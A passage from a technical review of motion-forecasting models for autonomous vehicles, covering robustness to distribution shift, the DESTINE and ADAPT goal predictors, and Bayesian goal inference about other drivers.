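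Their best-known result, a 25 to 38 percent change in minADE, is easy to misread as a rise in error. It is the average size of the change in each scene, whether for better or worse, as a share of the original average error:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,\text{minADE}_i^{\text{deleted}} - \text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\big|}{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}}.$$

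If one forecast gets 0.3 metres worse and another gets 0.2 metres better, the average absolute change is 0.25 metres, although the mean error rises by only 0.05. The mean error of the predictors that Roelofs and colleagues tested rose by about 2 to 8 percent, and for one of them, MultiPath++, the forecast improved in 43 percent of scenes. So deleting road users mostly shifted the errors in both directions rather than making the forecasts consistently worse. The predictors also distinguished relevant road users from irrelevant ones to some extent, since removing the causal road users changed minADE by 0.15 metres on average, while removing an equal number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.05.

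Both studies tested Wayformer. Its average error rose by 3 percent when the deletions were made in ordinary scenes, and by 23 percent in the 2026 benchmark. The comparison is rough because the two versions of Wayformer differ in size and training, but together with Naive's result it suggests that the selection of scenes raised error more than the deletions did.

Deleting irrelevant road users can also remove a goal from the forecast. In one scene, SceneTransformer stopped predicting a right turn after they were deleted, though the car did turn right. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that predictors partly infer where the road goes from the vehicles on it, even when they have a detailed map. If so, traffic serves as a scene-based goal cue that is unreliable on an empty street. Randomly leaving out stationary road users during training cut the mean error of one version of MultiPath++ from 0.90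 to 0.82 metres on the original scenes.

### Risky scenes

The safety score is a weighted sum of ordinary measures of danger, taken from the ego vehicle's point of view. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the software behind the score, which measures each road user's speed, acceleration and jerk, and how close each pair of road users comes to a conflict. One of the pair measures is the braking needed to avoid a crash, $\Delta v^2 / 2d$, where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed and $d$ the gap. For example, a car closing at 10 m/s on a car 20 metres ahead needs to brake at 2.5 m/s².

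This shift had the smallest effect of the three on final error and the largest on collisions. The collision rate rose for all five networks, by 8 to 45 percent. The two measures can diverge because moving a path sideways by half a metre hardly changes its final error but can take it through a cyclist. A lower average error doesn't guarantee fewer collisions. With the uniform split, Wayformer's final error on seen scenes was 2.3 metres and Naive's was 10.6, but Wayformer's collision rate was higher, at 6.0 percent against 4.8.

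Some of the increase comes from the scenes themselves, because when road users pass close to one another, a predicted path with the same error is more likely to collide with someone. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023), the study on which Navarro and colleagues based this split, measured that effect. It scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes for risk and withheld the top 20 percent. Each scene received two scores, one for the scene as recorded and one for how it might have gone if a driver had continued along the lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver would. A scene in which someone braked in time to avoid a collision could therefore count as risky.

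MTR's final error was 1.59 metres on both the ordinary and the risky scenes, but its collision rate, measured as the average number of collisions per predicted path, rose 127 percent, from 0.044 to 0.100. The rate for the recorded tracks, the paths people actually took, rose 240 percent, from 0.005 to 0.017. (Real crashes are rare in this data, so the measure presumably counts some close passes.) The gap between MTR and the recorded tracks widened from 0.039 to 0.083, so MTR's forecasts got worse by more than the scenes can account for. This gap is more informative than the percentages, which make it look as though MTR coped better than the real drivers. The 2026 benchmark doesn't report a collision rate for the recorded tracks, so its 25.6 percent figure can't be corrected in the same way.

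Stoler and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, penalising colliding forecasts in training, and also gave risky examples more weight. MTR's collision rate on the risky scenes fell by 14 percent, but its final error there (minFDE) rose from 1.59 metres to 1.91. That is a 20 percent increase, though they call the loss of accuracy slight. A developer who ranked predictors by minFDE would have chosen the version whose forecasts collide more often.

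### Familiar situations in new combinations

Risky scenes may be difficult without being unfamiliar. Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) tried to separate the two in *LongComp*. They described each road user's own movement, lane and nearby signs separately from the surrounding traffic. They then sorted each set of descriptions into 11 groups and withheld certain pairings of groups from training.

In the "closed-world" test, the training data include both halves of a pairing, but never together. For example, they might include cars slowing for a stop sign and cars being followed closely, but no car doing both. In the "open-world" test, at least one half is missing from the training data. The predictor was a very small MTR, with 2.5 million weights. Averaged over three error measures, its errors on unseen pairings were 5.0 percent higher in the closed-world test and 14.7 percent higher in the open-world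 test.

Both test sets were about 20 percent harder than the matching validation sets, measured by the error of a simple extrapolation of each road user's movement. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain why the second gap was almost three times the first. This is decent evidence that novelty itself increases prediction error, and that a predictor handles a new mixture of familiar situations much better than a situation absent from its training data.

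The researchers also added a set of small network modules, which the predictor combines differently for each situation, and trained the predictor to estimate how difficult each forecast would be. They report that this cut the gaps to 2.8 and 11.5 percent. However, they measured those gaps from the original predictor's error on seen pairings, and the new predictor had a lower error on those pairings. Measured from its own error on seen pairings, the new predictor's gap was about 7 percent in the closed-world test, wider than before, and about 13 percent in the open-world test. The additions made the predictor more accurate nearly everywhere, but in the closed-world test they helped more with familiar situations than with unfamiliar ones.

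### Quality and stability

A percentage rise hides where a predictor started, and a poor predictor may lose little because it had little to lose. Navarro and colleagues therefore give each predictor two scores. Both start from a ratio of errors on the same kind of scene:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{error of the reference}}{\text{error of the predictor}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the predictor did better than the reference. The reference is Naive for quality, and the same predictor trained and tested with the uniform split for stability. The researchers take the geometric mean of the seen and unseen ratios, then average the results over five measures: minADE, minFDE, Brier-minFDE, miss rate and collision rate.

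Take MTR's final error in the layout test. On seen layouts Naive's error was 8.042 metres and MTR's was 3.240, a ratio of 2.48. On unseen layouts the errors were 7.676 and 3.486, a ratio of 2.20. The quality component is

$$\sqrt{2.48 \times 2.20} \approx 2.34.$$

For stability, MTR's errors with the uniform split were 3.316 and 3.323 metres, so the ratios are $3.316/3.240 = 1.02$ and $3.323/3.486 = 0.95$, with a geometric mean of 0.99. MTR's full stability score in this test is slightly higher, at 1.009, because its collision rate was lower than with the uniform split. A model can therefore score 1 on stability despite larger errors in metres if it has fewer collisions.

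Averaged over the three shifts, the scores are:

| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The stability ranking is nearly the reverse of the quality ranking. This is partly arithmetic, since an extra half metre is 20 percent of a 2.5-metre error but only 5 percent of a 10-metre one. Odd maps and strange crowds also can't distort Naive's predictions, because it uses neither as input. Navarro and colleagues point out that the formulas don't force this reversal, and they take it as a sign that the two scores measure different things.

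That conclusion depends heavily on one training run. Naive's final error was about 10.6 metres on both seen and unseen scenes with the uniform split, but 8.0 metres on seen scenes and 7.7 on unseen ones in the layout test. The layout test only rearranges the same 45,000 scenarios, which cannot make both groups easier at once, so most likely one run of Naive turned out better than the other. In the layout test, the better run gave Naive a stability score of 1.19 and lowered the other models' quality scores, which are measured against Naive's results.

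Without the layout test, the reversal disappears. MTR and Wayformer then have the two highest scores for both stability (about 0.98 each) and quality, while Naive drops to fourth in stability. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, which makes it impossible to tell the effect of a shift from luck, although they argue that the single run means all the differences they report are due to the shifts. The percentage changes from seen to unseen scenes are more reliable than the stability scores, because each one compares a trained network with itself.

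### Unusual layouts and fixed goal points

If fixed goal points were the main reason that predictors fail on unfamiliar roads, MTR, which uses the same 64 in every scene, should have suffered more than the others when Navarro and colleagues withheld the atypical layouts. It lost the least of the four:

| Predictor | Final error, seen layouts | Final error, unseen layouts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
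| MTR | 3.24 m | 3.49 m | +7.6% |
| Wayformer | 2.72 m | 2.93 m | +8.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 3.88 m | 4.56 m | +17.5% |
| AutoBot | 2.53 m | 3.46 m | +36.6% |

AutoBot has no fixed goal points, yet its error rose almost five times as much as MTR's in percentage terms. Wayformer has none either, and it did about as well as MTR. Fixed goal points alone therefore can't explain why predictors get worse on new layouts, and removing them doesn't guarantee a more robust predictor.

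The result still doesn't show that fixed points are harmless. The four networks also differ in size, training method and how they process the map, and any of these could matter more than the goals. For example, MTR's use of the map around each path may make up for badly placed points. To isolate the effect of the points, researchers would have to train one network with and without them and test both versions on road layouts withheld from training. Demmler and colleagues compared different sets of points in MTR, but they didn't withhold any kind of road.

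The MTR in this test was also weak. *UniTraj* (2024) reports that full-size MTR beat AutoBot on Waymo's data, with a Brier-minFDE of 2.12 against 2.47, after training on about 1.8 million trajectories. In the 2026 benchmark, where the models trained on only about 31,500 scenarios, MTR did worse than AutoBot even with the uniform split, at 3.84 against 3.20. A predictor that has learned less from familiar layouts has less accuracy to lose on unfamiliar ones.

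AutoBot's figures are odd enough to cast doubt on the 36.6 percent. Forecast errors normally grow with time, so the average error along a path should be well below the final error. For the other networks, the average is a little over a third of the final error. With the uniform split, AutoBot's average error on seen scenes is 2.48 metres and its final error is 2.52 metres. In the safety test, its average error is larger than its final error. *UniTraj* shows no such pattern for the same design on the nuScenes data, where the average error was 1.28 metres and the Brier-minFDE was 3.55.

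AutoBot's confidence scores look wrong too. Subtracting minFDE from Brier-minFDE leaves the average penalty for misplaced confidence, which for AutoBot is 0.69 on every split, seen and unseen. A predictor that gave each of its six paths the same probability would get the same penalty, since $(1 - \tfrac{1}{6})^2 \approx 0.694$. So this AutoBot apparently never learned to rank its paths, or the evaluation didn't use its rankings. Navarro and colleagues mention neither oddity. The near-tie between MTR and Wayformer is therefore better evidence about fixed goal points than the wide gap between MTR and AutoBot.

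The withheld layouts are also simpler than the ones in training. The predictors learned on dense networks of junctions, wide avenues and parking areas, and were tested on long, straight corridors with few crossings. Naive's error fell by 4.6 percent there, so the driving was no harder to extrapolate. The other four predictors still got worse, which suggests that the unfamiliar maps impaired their predictions.

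But straight corridors are easy for MTR's fixed goal points, because most cars in a corridor will end up straight ahead, where several of the points lie. Training on corridors and testing on complicated junctions would be a harder test, because points learned on corridors would hardly cover the places where drivers end up at junctions. The benchmark's formulation allows this reversed split, but Navarro and colleagues didn't run it.

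## Generating goal queries from the scene: DESTINE

AutoBot and Wayformer have no fixed goal points, yet their forecasts still got worse on unfamiliar road layouts. Karim, Shabestary and Rasouli (2023), in *DESTINE*, had already argued that the underlying problem is network parameters that stay the same in every scene. Their predictor, also called DESTINE, computes part of its goal predictor afresh for each scene, which they claim makes it generalise better to scenes unlike its training data.

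The DESTINE paper makes two criticisms of earlier predictors. One is that they take goals from static cues, such as lane centrelines, or from memory banks, which do poorly on unfamiliar scenes. The other is that TNT, DenseTNT and similar predictors have "static architectures", whose weights don't change with the scene. The two criticisms call for different fixes. A network with fixed weights can output a goal at any coordinates, on or off a lane, so a designer can drop the lane candidates without generating weights from the scene.

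DESTINE makes both changes. It still takes the map as input, but it doesn't choose from candidates placed on the lanes, so the hard coverage limit in the driveway example doesn't apply. The network can place a goal in the driveway, though whether it does depends on what it learned in training.

### From the scene to a path

DESTINE's encoder follows the design of HiVT, a 2022 predictor whose results are also the closest to DESTINE's. The encoder takes a patch with a 50-metre radius around each road user and models how the road users in it relate to one another at each moment. It then relates the moments to each other, adds lane information, and passes information between patches to produce a numerical summary of each road user's situation.

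The network combines these summaries with six intention embeddings, vectors that label the six modes. The embeddings are meant to stop the network from predicting the same future six times, and they have no set meaning such as "turn left".

A component called the goal transformer then produces the goal queries. They begin as random vectors and pass through four layers, each of which updates them in three operations:

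$$Q \leftarrow \text{SelfAttention}(Q), \qquad Q \leftarrow \text{CrossAttention}(Q, h), \qquad Q \leftarrow \text{MLP}(Q).$$

Here $Q$ is the set of queries and $h$ is the encoded scene with its intention embeddings. Self-attention passes information between the queries, and cross-attention passes information from the scene to the queries. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a stack of layers that each multiply their input by a matrix of weights and apply a nonlinear function. DESTINE combines the finished queries with $h$ to get six goals. Each goal consists of five numbers: two coordinates, the uncertainty in each, and a confidence score.

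DESTINE predicts the path to each goal in two stages. It first predicts one coarse path with a position every second, and this step may also shift the goal a little. Karim and colleagues use a single coarse path per goal because there is usually only one likely route between two known points a short distance apart. A second network then uses the coarse path to predict a fine one with ten positions per second.

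The last step, temporal transductive alignment, smooths the fine path. Real vehicles can't zigzag from one tenth of a second to the next, so the network adjusts each predicted position using others within a two-second window. Karim and colleagues abbreviate the step to TTA, which in other papers often stands for test-time adaptation, but their method does not update any weights at test time.

DESTINE was trained in two phases. For the first 60 rounds, the coarse-path network received each driver's true endpoint, so it could learn to draw paths before the predicted goals were accurate. For the next 20 rounds, it received the predicted goals, as it would on the road.

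### Fixed weights and generated weights

Karim and colleagues write an ordinary goal predictor as

$$G = F(W, h),$$

where $G$ is the set of predicted goals, $F$ is the operation the network performs, $W$ is its weights and $h$ is the encoded scene. Training sets $W$, and it doesn't change afterwards. DESTINE splits the calculation in two:

$$Q = F_d(W_d, h), \qquad G = F_q(Q, h).$$

$F_d$ is the goal transformer, $W_d$ its weights and $Q$ the queries it generates. $F_q$ combines the queries with the scene to give the goals. Karim and colleagues compare $F_q$ to a single layer of an ordinary network, a matrix multiplication with $Q$ in place of the weights. They took the idea from "dynamic filters" in image recognition, where a network generates a filter and then applies it to the image.

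A toy example with two inputs shows the difference. Let $h$ contain a car's speed $v$, in metres per second, and the angle $\theta$, in radians, between its heading and the lane. We want to predict how far the car will move sideways in three seconds. If it keeps the same speed and heading and the angle is small, it will move about $3v\theta$ metres.

A single layer with fixed weights computes $w_1 v + w_2 \theta$. If every car in the training data drove at 10 m/s, $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 30$ would fit the data perfectly. A car driving at 5 m/s with an angle of 0.2 will move 3 metres sideways, but the layer predicts $30 \times 0.2 = 6$ metres.

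A generated layer first computes its weight from the speed and then applies it to the angle:

$$Q = W_d\, v, \qquad G = Q\,\theta, \qquad \text{with } W_d = 3.$$

At 10 m/s the generated weight is 30, the same as the fixed weight. At 5 m/s it drops to 15, and the prediction is 3 metres, which is correct. Training set $W_d$ to 3, and it was the same for both cars, so only $Q$ changed.

The example favors generated weights because it assumes that training found the right generator. If all the training cars drove at 10 m/s, a generator that always outputs 30 would fit the data as well as one that outputs three times the speed, but the first would be wrong for the slow car. With training cars at 10 and 20 m/s, the generator would have to output 30 and 60, and the simplest way to do that is to multiply the speed by 3. So the generated layer handles the new case if the training data show how the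 two numbers combine and they combine the same way in the new case.

Generating the weights also can't add information that is missing from the input. If a driver will turn left from a straight-on lane but the car is still pointing straight ahead, then $\theta = 0$, so the toy layer predicts no sideways movement whatever weight it generates. DESTINE's input also includes the side street and the car's deceleration, but the model still needs to have learned that this combination sometimes precedes an illegal turn.

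If we substitute the first of DESTINE's equations into the second, we get

$$G = F_q\big(F_d(W_d, h),\, h\big),$$

which is again a fixed function of frozen weights and the scene. It has the same form as $G = F(W, h)$, with a more elaborate $F$. An MLP with several layers can also respond to one input differently depending on another, and given enough units it can approximate $3v\theta$ closely over the range of speeds in its training data. DESTINE's design may make certain functions easier to learn, and that could be valuable. But it does not adapt to new scenes in a sense that ordinary networks don't.

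The word "dynamic" can also suggest that DESTINE follows a driver's changing intentions, which Karim and colleagues say older methods handle poorly. In one of their examples, a car's heading changes near the end of the two observed seconds, and DESTINE gives a turn high confidence while keeping a path straight ahead as an alternative. The forecast is sensible, but a predictor with fixed weights could also have used the change of heading, because it was already in the input.

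### Results on Argoverse

Karim and colleagues tested DESTINE on the first Argoverse dataset. It beat HiVT on nearly every measure, though by very different margins on the two sets of scenes:

| Measure | HiVT | DESTINE |
|---|---|---|
| Final error, best of six (validation) | 0.97 m | 0.90 m |
| Miss rate (validation) | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Forecasts that leave the road (validation) | 2.36% | 2.05% |
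| Final error, best of six (test) | 1.17 m | 1.15 m |
| Final error, top path (test) | 3.53 m | 3.49 m |
| Computing time | 69 ms | 94 ms |

The 7-centimetre lead on the validation scenes shrank to 2 centimetres on the test scenes. One likely reason is that Karim and colleagues used the validation scenes to compare design options, including the number of layers and the spacing of the waypoints. Settings chosen for doing well on particular scenes usually do slightly worse on others. The test result is the safer guide because the true endpoints of the test scenes are not public.

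DESTINE hardly improved the ranking of the paths. The error of its top-ranked path fell by about 1 percent, from 3.5 metres. If the Cruise car's predictor in San Francisco included the oncoming vehicle's true path but ranked it too low, an improvement of this size would have made little difference.

The extra computing takes 25 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 centimetres. Karim and colleagues hadn't optimised the code and consider the extra time worthwhile for a safety-critical use. The delay is probably acceptable, but a gain of 2 centimetres is small for a calculation that takes 36 percent longer.

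The validation results also make lane-based goals look worse than they are. They include a miss rate of 21 percent for TNT, while TNT's developers reported 9.3 percent on Argoverse's validation scenes. Karim and colleagues used an unofficial copy of TNT's code, which evidently performs much worse than the original. When DenseTNT's developers tuned it to minimise misses, it missed in 7.0 percent of cases, compared with 8.1 percent for DESTINE, although DenseTNT's final error was higher.

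DESTINE's training, validation and test scenes all come from one dataset, divided in the standard way, so its results don't test the claim about unfamiliar scenes. Some of the scenes must contain odd manoeuvres, but Karim and colleagues don't report results for those separately. They explain that driving datasets differ so much in format and scoring that researchers commonly use a single large one. That was a fair description of the field in 2023, before UniTraj put several datasets into a common format.

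*Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* altered the roads in Argoverse scenes to see whether predictors would follow them. Karim and colleagues took DESTINE's two off-road measures from that study but did not use its altered roads, which would have been a suitable test. Keeping more forecasts on the road shows that DESTINE uses the map well on ordinary scenes, but it would be a disadvantage when a driver is heading into an unmapped car park.

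### What the goal comparison shows

The experiment closest to the claim replaces DESTINE's goal transformer with an MLP whose weights stay fixed. The rest of the model stays the same. The figures are for the validation scenes, with the final error of the best of six paths:

| Goal predictor | Layers | Final error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight MLP | 2 | 0.95 m | 0.088 |
| Fixed-weight MLP | 4 | 0.94 m | 0.088 |
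| Fixed-weight MLP | 6 | 0.94 m | 0.087 |
| Goal transformer | 2 | 0.93 m | 0.083 |
| Goal transformer | 4 | 0.90 m | 0.081 |

The four-layer goal transformer reduced the final error by 4 centimetres compared with the best MLP, and cut the miss rate from 8.7 to 8.1 percent, or roughly 250 fewer misses in about 41,000 validation scenes. The reduction in error grew with time, from 1 centimetre after one second to 2 after two seconds and 4 after three, as we would expect from better goals. Adding layers to the MLP did almost nothing, so its performance probably wasn't limited by its depth.

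However, the two versions differ in more than where their weights come from. The goal transformer uses attention, which, unlike the MLP, lets the six queries exchange information and pick out parts of the encoded scene. The transformer is probably also much larger. Karim and colleagues give no weight counts, but they set the transformer's width to 128. In a standard transformer of that width, the attention in four layers alone has about 524,000 weights, whereas six plain layers of the same width have about 98,000. Any of these differences could account for a difference of 4 centimetres.

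The researchers could have isolated the effect of the generated weights by keeping the attention layers and using a fixed matrix in the last step to turn their output into goals. They could also have generated the weights with an MLP instead of attention. Repeated training runs would have helped too, because the researchers report a single figure for each version, and the errors of two networks with identical designs can easily differ by a centimetre.

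A second experiment built DESTINE up part by part. With only the fine-path network, the final error was 0.96 metres, already slightly better than HiVT. Adding the goal transformer reduced it to 0.94, the waypoints to 0.93, and the final alignment step, which smooths the output, to 0.90. In this order, the goal transformer accounted for 2 of the 6 centimetres of improvement and alignment for 3. In the comparison with the MLP, where the other parts were already in place, the goal transformer reduced the error by 4 centimetres. It seems to help more when the later stages can use its goals, but the differences are small, so this conclusion is tentative.

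The alignment step depended heavily on its two-second window. Without the window, every predicted position could draw on every other, and the final error rose to 0.97 metres, higher than with no alignment step.

### Generated weights without attention

Aydemir, Akan and Güney (2023), in *ADAPT*, ran a cleaner comparison. Their predictor, ADAPT, has a small network that literally outputs the weights of another. If $f$ is the encoded road user and $\tilde{f}$ the same information after an MLP, the predicted endpoint is

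$$\hat{y} = W_2\, \text{ReLU}\big(\text{norm}(W_1 f)\big), \qquad W_1 = D_1 \tilde{f}, \quad W_2 = D_2 \tilde{f}.$$

$D_1$ and $D_2$ stay the same after training, but the network computes new $W_1$ and $W_2$ for each road user. "Norm" rescales the numbers to a standard range, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This part of the network does not use attention.

Aydemir and colleagues compared generated weights with fixed ones on INTERACTION, a dataset of 62,022 scenes in which the predictor must forecast every road user at once. Generating the weights reduced the final error from 0.425 metres to 0.344 and the miss rate from 1.7 percent to 1.0. It also gave the model more trainable weights, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a 19 percent reduction in final error is good evidence that generated weights can help.

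The generated weights help here because ADAPT, to save time, describes all road users in one shared coordinate system. A car that drives 20 metres forward while heading east ends up at $(20, 0)$, and one that does the same heading north ends up at $(0, 20)$. To predict both, the network has to rotate the movement, which means multiplying distances by functions of the heading, much as the toy example multiplies speed by angle. Consistent with this, cars in the same lane received nearly identical weights even when far apart, and cars driving in opposite directions received opposite weights.

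When ADAPT instead describes the scene from one road user's point of view, most of this work is unnecessary, and Aydemir and colleagues use fixed weights. On Argoverse's validation scenes, the fixed version had a final error of 0.95 metres, and the generated version, in shared coordinates, had 0.97. On the test scenes, the fixed version's final error was 1.17 metres, 2 centimetres more than DESTINE's. For its most confident path, the error was 3.50 metres, 1 centimetre more than DESTINE's. DESTINE's encoder already centres the coordinates on each road user, so DESTINE has less to gain from generated weights than ADAPT does on INTERACTION.

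ADAPT's robustness test is hard to interpret. Aydemir and colleagues added random errors to the input coordinates, and even when these errors averaged 2.56 metres, the final error rose only from 0.344 to 0.361 metres. A network can't locate a car to within 36 centimetres from positions that are wrong by metres, even if it averages several of them. Most likely the network still received an accurate current position, since ADAPT also feeds each road user's latest location and heading directly into the endpoint predictor. The test also measures robustness to faulty recordings rather than to unfamiliar roads or behaviour, and it doesn't compare ADAPT with a fixed-weight version.

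Aydemir and colleagues also found that ADAPT missed U-turns and abrupt lane changes on Argoverse, which they attribute to the rarity of such manoeuvres in training. In another case, the map lacked the lane a driver took, and all the forecasts clustered on a left turn. These failures came from the fixed-weight version, so we can't tell from them whether the version with generated weights would have predicted the manoeuvres.

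### The case for better generalisation

DESTINE's design plausibly helps in some unfamiliar scenes, because many scenes are new only in how they combine familiar features. A predictor's training data may include cars slowing down, cars drifting left and side streets without traffic lights, but never all three together from a straight-on lane. Attention computes each feature's relevance from the features themselves, so it can combine two that never occurred together in training. A network that has learned the multiplication in the toy example can apply it to a new pairing of speed and angle, whereas an MLP with fixed weights might only have memorised the pairs in its training data.

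LongComp provides some indirect support. The small MTR it tested also uses queries and attention, and it handled new pairings of familiar situations better than situations missing from its training data. DESTINE may behave similarly. But LongComp did not test a version of the predictor without attention, which might have done just as well.

Evidence from outside driving is mixed. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) describes a network that generates the weights of a second network, meant to solve small puzzles on a one-dimensional grid. The generator takes a few worked examples of a rule, such as mirroring a pattern, and outputs weights that should apply the rule to a new pattern. In one test, the researchers withheld each of 14 rules in turn from training. The generated networks exactly solved some puzzles that used a withheld rule. They had more trouble exactly solving puzzles that combined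 two familiar rules, such as mirroring a pattern and then filling it in. The argument for DESTINE relies on this kind of recombination.

The puzzle generator also has an advantage over DESTINE because its worked examples include the right answers, which reveal the new rule. DESTINE's input is two seconds of a driver's movement, with no example of what that driver does next.

In *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, the generator did better on familiar rules but worse on new ones when it was also given the rule's identity. The ranking of driving predictors in Yao's transfer tests reversed in a similar way. Argoverse results alone therefore can't rule out that DESTINE's 4-centimetre gain comes with worse performance in unfamiliar scenes.

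### Tests since 2023

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested DESTINE on another dataset or on kinds of scene withheld from training. The ControlledShifts benchmark doesn't include it. Demmler and colleagues tested goals computed for each scene, but they used a fixed procedure to derive the goals from the map, whereas DESTINE generates its goals with a trained network.

DESTINE's general approach has become common. According to *CDKFormer* (2025), most recent predictors use queries to produce their paths, a method that comes from DETR, a 2020 object detector. Earlier predictors, such as MTR, started from predefined queries that marked possible endpoints. Newer ones, such as QCNet, learn their queries and use attention to add information from the scene to them.

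That makes QCNet the model most similar to DESTINE with published transfer results. In Yao's tests, its errors rose sharply in both directions despite its learned queries. We can't tell from those tests whether the errors would have risen more with a fixed-weight MLP in place of the queries.

*Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* (2025) tested another query-based predictor, PerReg+, on nuScenes after training it on Waymo's data. In PerReg+, six queries produce the paths and the others serve as "registers", which hold information about the scene without making forecasts. The registers reduced Brier-minFDE by 11 percent compared with a version in which every query made a forecast and the network merged the results. This shows that how a predictor uses its queries matters, but not whether having queries helps, since both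 versions had them. PerReg+ also doesn't rely on queries alone in a new place; its developers adapt it by updating a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, with the rest of the network frozen.

Researchers could test DESTINE's claim without collecting new data, because Navarro and colleagues designed their benchmark so that others can add new kinds of shift. For one shift, researchers could train without roundabouts, which Wang and colleagues give as an example of an unfamiliar input. For another, they could withhold drivers who ended up far from any legal route. They would then train DESTINE's encoder with the goal transformer, and again with an attention network of the same size whose last layer is fixed. If generating the weights is what helps, the goal transformer's lead over the other network should be larger on the withheld scenes than on the familiar ones.

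## Revising beliefs about a goal while watching

DESTINE predicts goals from two seconds of movement and keeps no running estimate of what a driver intends. Recursive goal inference keeps such an estimate and revises it by Bayes' rule with each new observation. The first estimate, or prior, often comes from the lane. Each observation then shifts the estimate by an amount that depends on the likelihood, the probability that a driver with a given goal would move that way.

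Revising beliefs about a driver's goal while watching them could help when the driver ignores lane markings, because their movements can outweigh the evidence from the lane. It can only help if the belief changes before the self-driving car must act.

### How long the belief takes to shift

Take an invented case modelled on the Cruise crash, in which a vehicle in a right-turn lane goes straight on at 40 mph. With two goals, straight on ($S$) and right ($R$), Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

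$$\frac{b_n(S)}{b_n(R)} = \frac{b_0(S)}{b_0(R)} \times \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(o_t \mid S,\, o_{1:t-1})}{p(o_t \mid R,\, o_{1:t-1})}.$$

Suppose a predictor assigns a prior of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, to a driver in a turn lane going straight on. It receives an observation every 0.1 seconds. Because the vehicle isn't slowing down, each observation is twice as likely if the driver is going straight on as if the driver is turning, so the odds double each time. The table also shows the results for a prior of 0.001.

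| Observations | Distance travelled | Probability of "straight on", prior 0.05 | Probability of "straight on", prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 m | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 9 m | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 14 m | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 18 m | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 14 | 25 m | 0.999 | 0.94 |

With the larger prior, the probability of "straight on" passes one half at the fifth observation, after about 9 metres. With a prior 50 times smaller, this takes ten observations and about 18 metres, and with a prior of zero it never happens. Giving a tiny probability to a goal that seems very unlikely therefore does little harm and may prevent a serious prediction error.

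In practice, recognising a goal takes longer than this because successive observations aren't independent. A vehicle travelling at 40 mph will still be doing nearly 40 mph a tenth of a second later, whatever its driver intends, so the second reading mostly repeats the first. Software that treats the two as separate evidence becomes too confident too soon. If independent two-to-one evidence arrived only every 0.3 seconds, five pieces of it would take 1.5 seconds, and the vehicle would have covered 27 metres. A driver who plans to turn right may also not have started braking while still far from the corner, so the earliest readings may favour neither goal.

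Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, simulated what this delay can do. A self-driving car turns left at a junction without traffic lights while an oncoming car either goes straight on or turns left. At first the self-driving car follows a path that is safe in both cases. Then it commits to a plan for one of them. The researchers compared committing after 0.33 seconds, which allows fewer than four observations, with waiting for the worst-case learning time. That is the longest a driver could keep the belief in the true goal below 90 percent by choosing ambiguous movements that still plausibly fit the goal. The figures are the average smallest gap between the cars, and a negative gap means that they overlapped:

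| When the car commits | Correct prior | Even prior | Wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 0.33 seconds | 0.19 m | −0.76 m | −1.55 m |
| After the worst-case learning time | 0.58 m | 0.55 m | 0.54 m |

A car that waited long enough was about as safe with a wrong prior as with a correct one. With a correct prior, it ended 2.3 metres from its destination on average, compared with 5.1 metres for the car that committed early. With an even prior, the distances were 3.4 and 6.1 metres. With a wrong prior, both cars ended just over 5 metres away. A car that guarded against both goals throughout kept a larger gap of 0.73 metres but ended 6.9 metres from its destination.

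Bajcsy and colleagues used the 0.33-second rule to show how an uninformed choice can fail, so it doesn't fairly represent what a careful engineer would build. The gaps also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.9 metres in the second row, so an average of half a metre doesn't show that every run was safe. The worst-case time covers only the two listed goals, so neither plan would fit if the oncoming driver stopped in the junction.

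A planner can also try to shorten the wait by acting in ways meant to make other drivers' intentions clearer. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) proposes a planner that does this and updates its belief about those intentions by Bayes' rule. Engineers choose the likelihood settings for its list of intentions in advance, so the planner revises its belief during the drive using a fixed standard for judging the evidence.

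### Asking what a sensible driver would do

The two-to-one ratio in the example was an assumption, and a working system has to calculate it. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, did this with a planner. Their system, IGP2, lists the places a vehicle could be heading for, such as the visible ends of the connecting roads, and plans two drives to each. One is the best drive from where the vehicle first appeared. The other follows what the vehicle has actually done and then continues as well as possible. If $\hat r$ is the reward for the first drive and $\bar r$ the reward for the second, the likelihood of the observed movement is

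$$L = \exp\big(\beta\,(\bar r - \hat r)\big), \qquad \beta = 1.$$

The reward depends on travel time and comfort, among other things. Suppose a vehicle stops at a junction, and stopping lowers its reward by 3 points if it is going straight on but by nothing if it is waiting to turn right. The likelihoods of the stop are then $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ and 1, so seeing it multiplies the odds of a right turn by about 20.

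Wang and colleagues point out that this method, called inverse planning, assumes that drivers act rationally. A driver with a good reason that the self-driving car can't see will look irrational. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) therefore extends IGP2 to infer hidden objects and goals together. If a car stops for no visible reason, the extended version can allow for something coming from behind a parked lorry.

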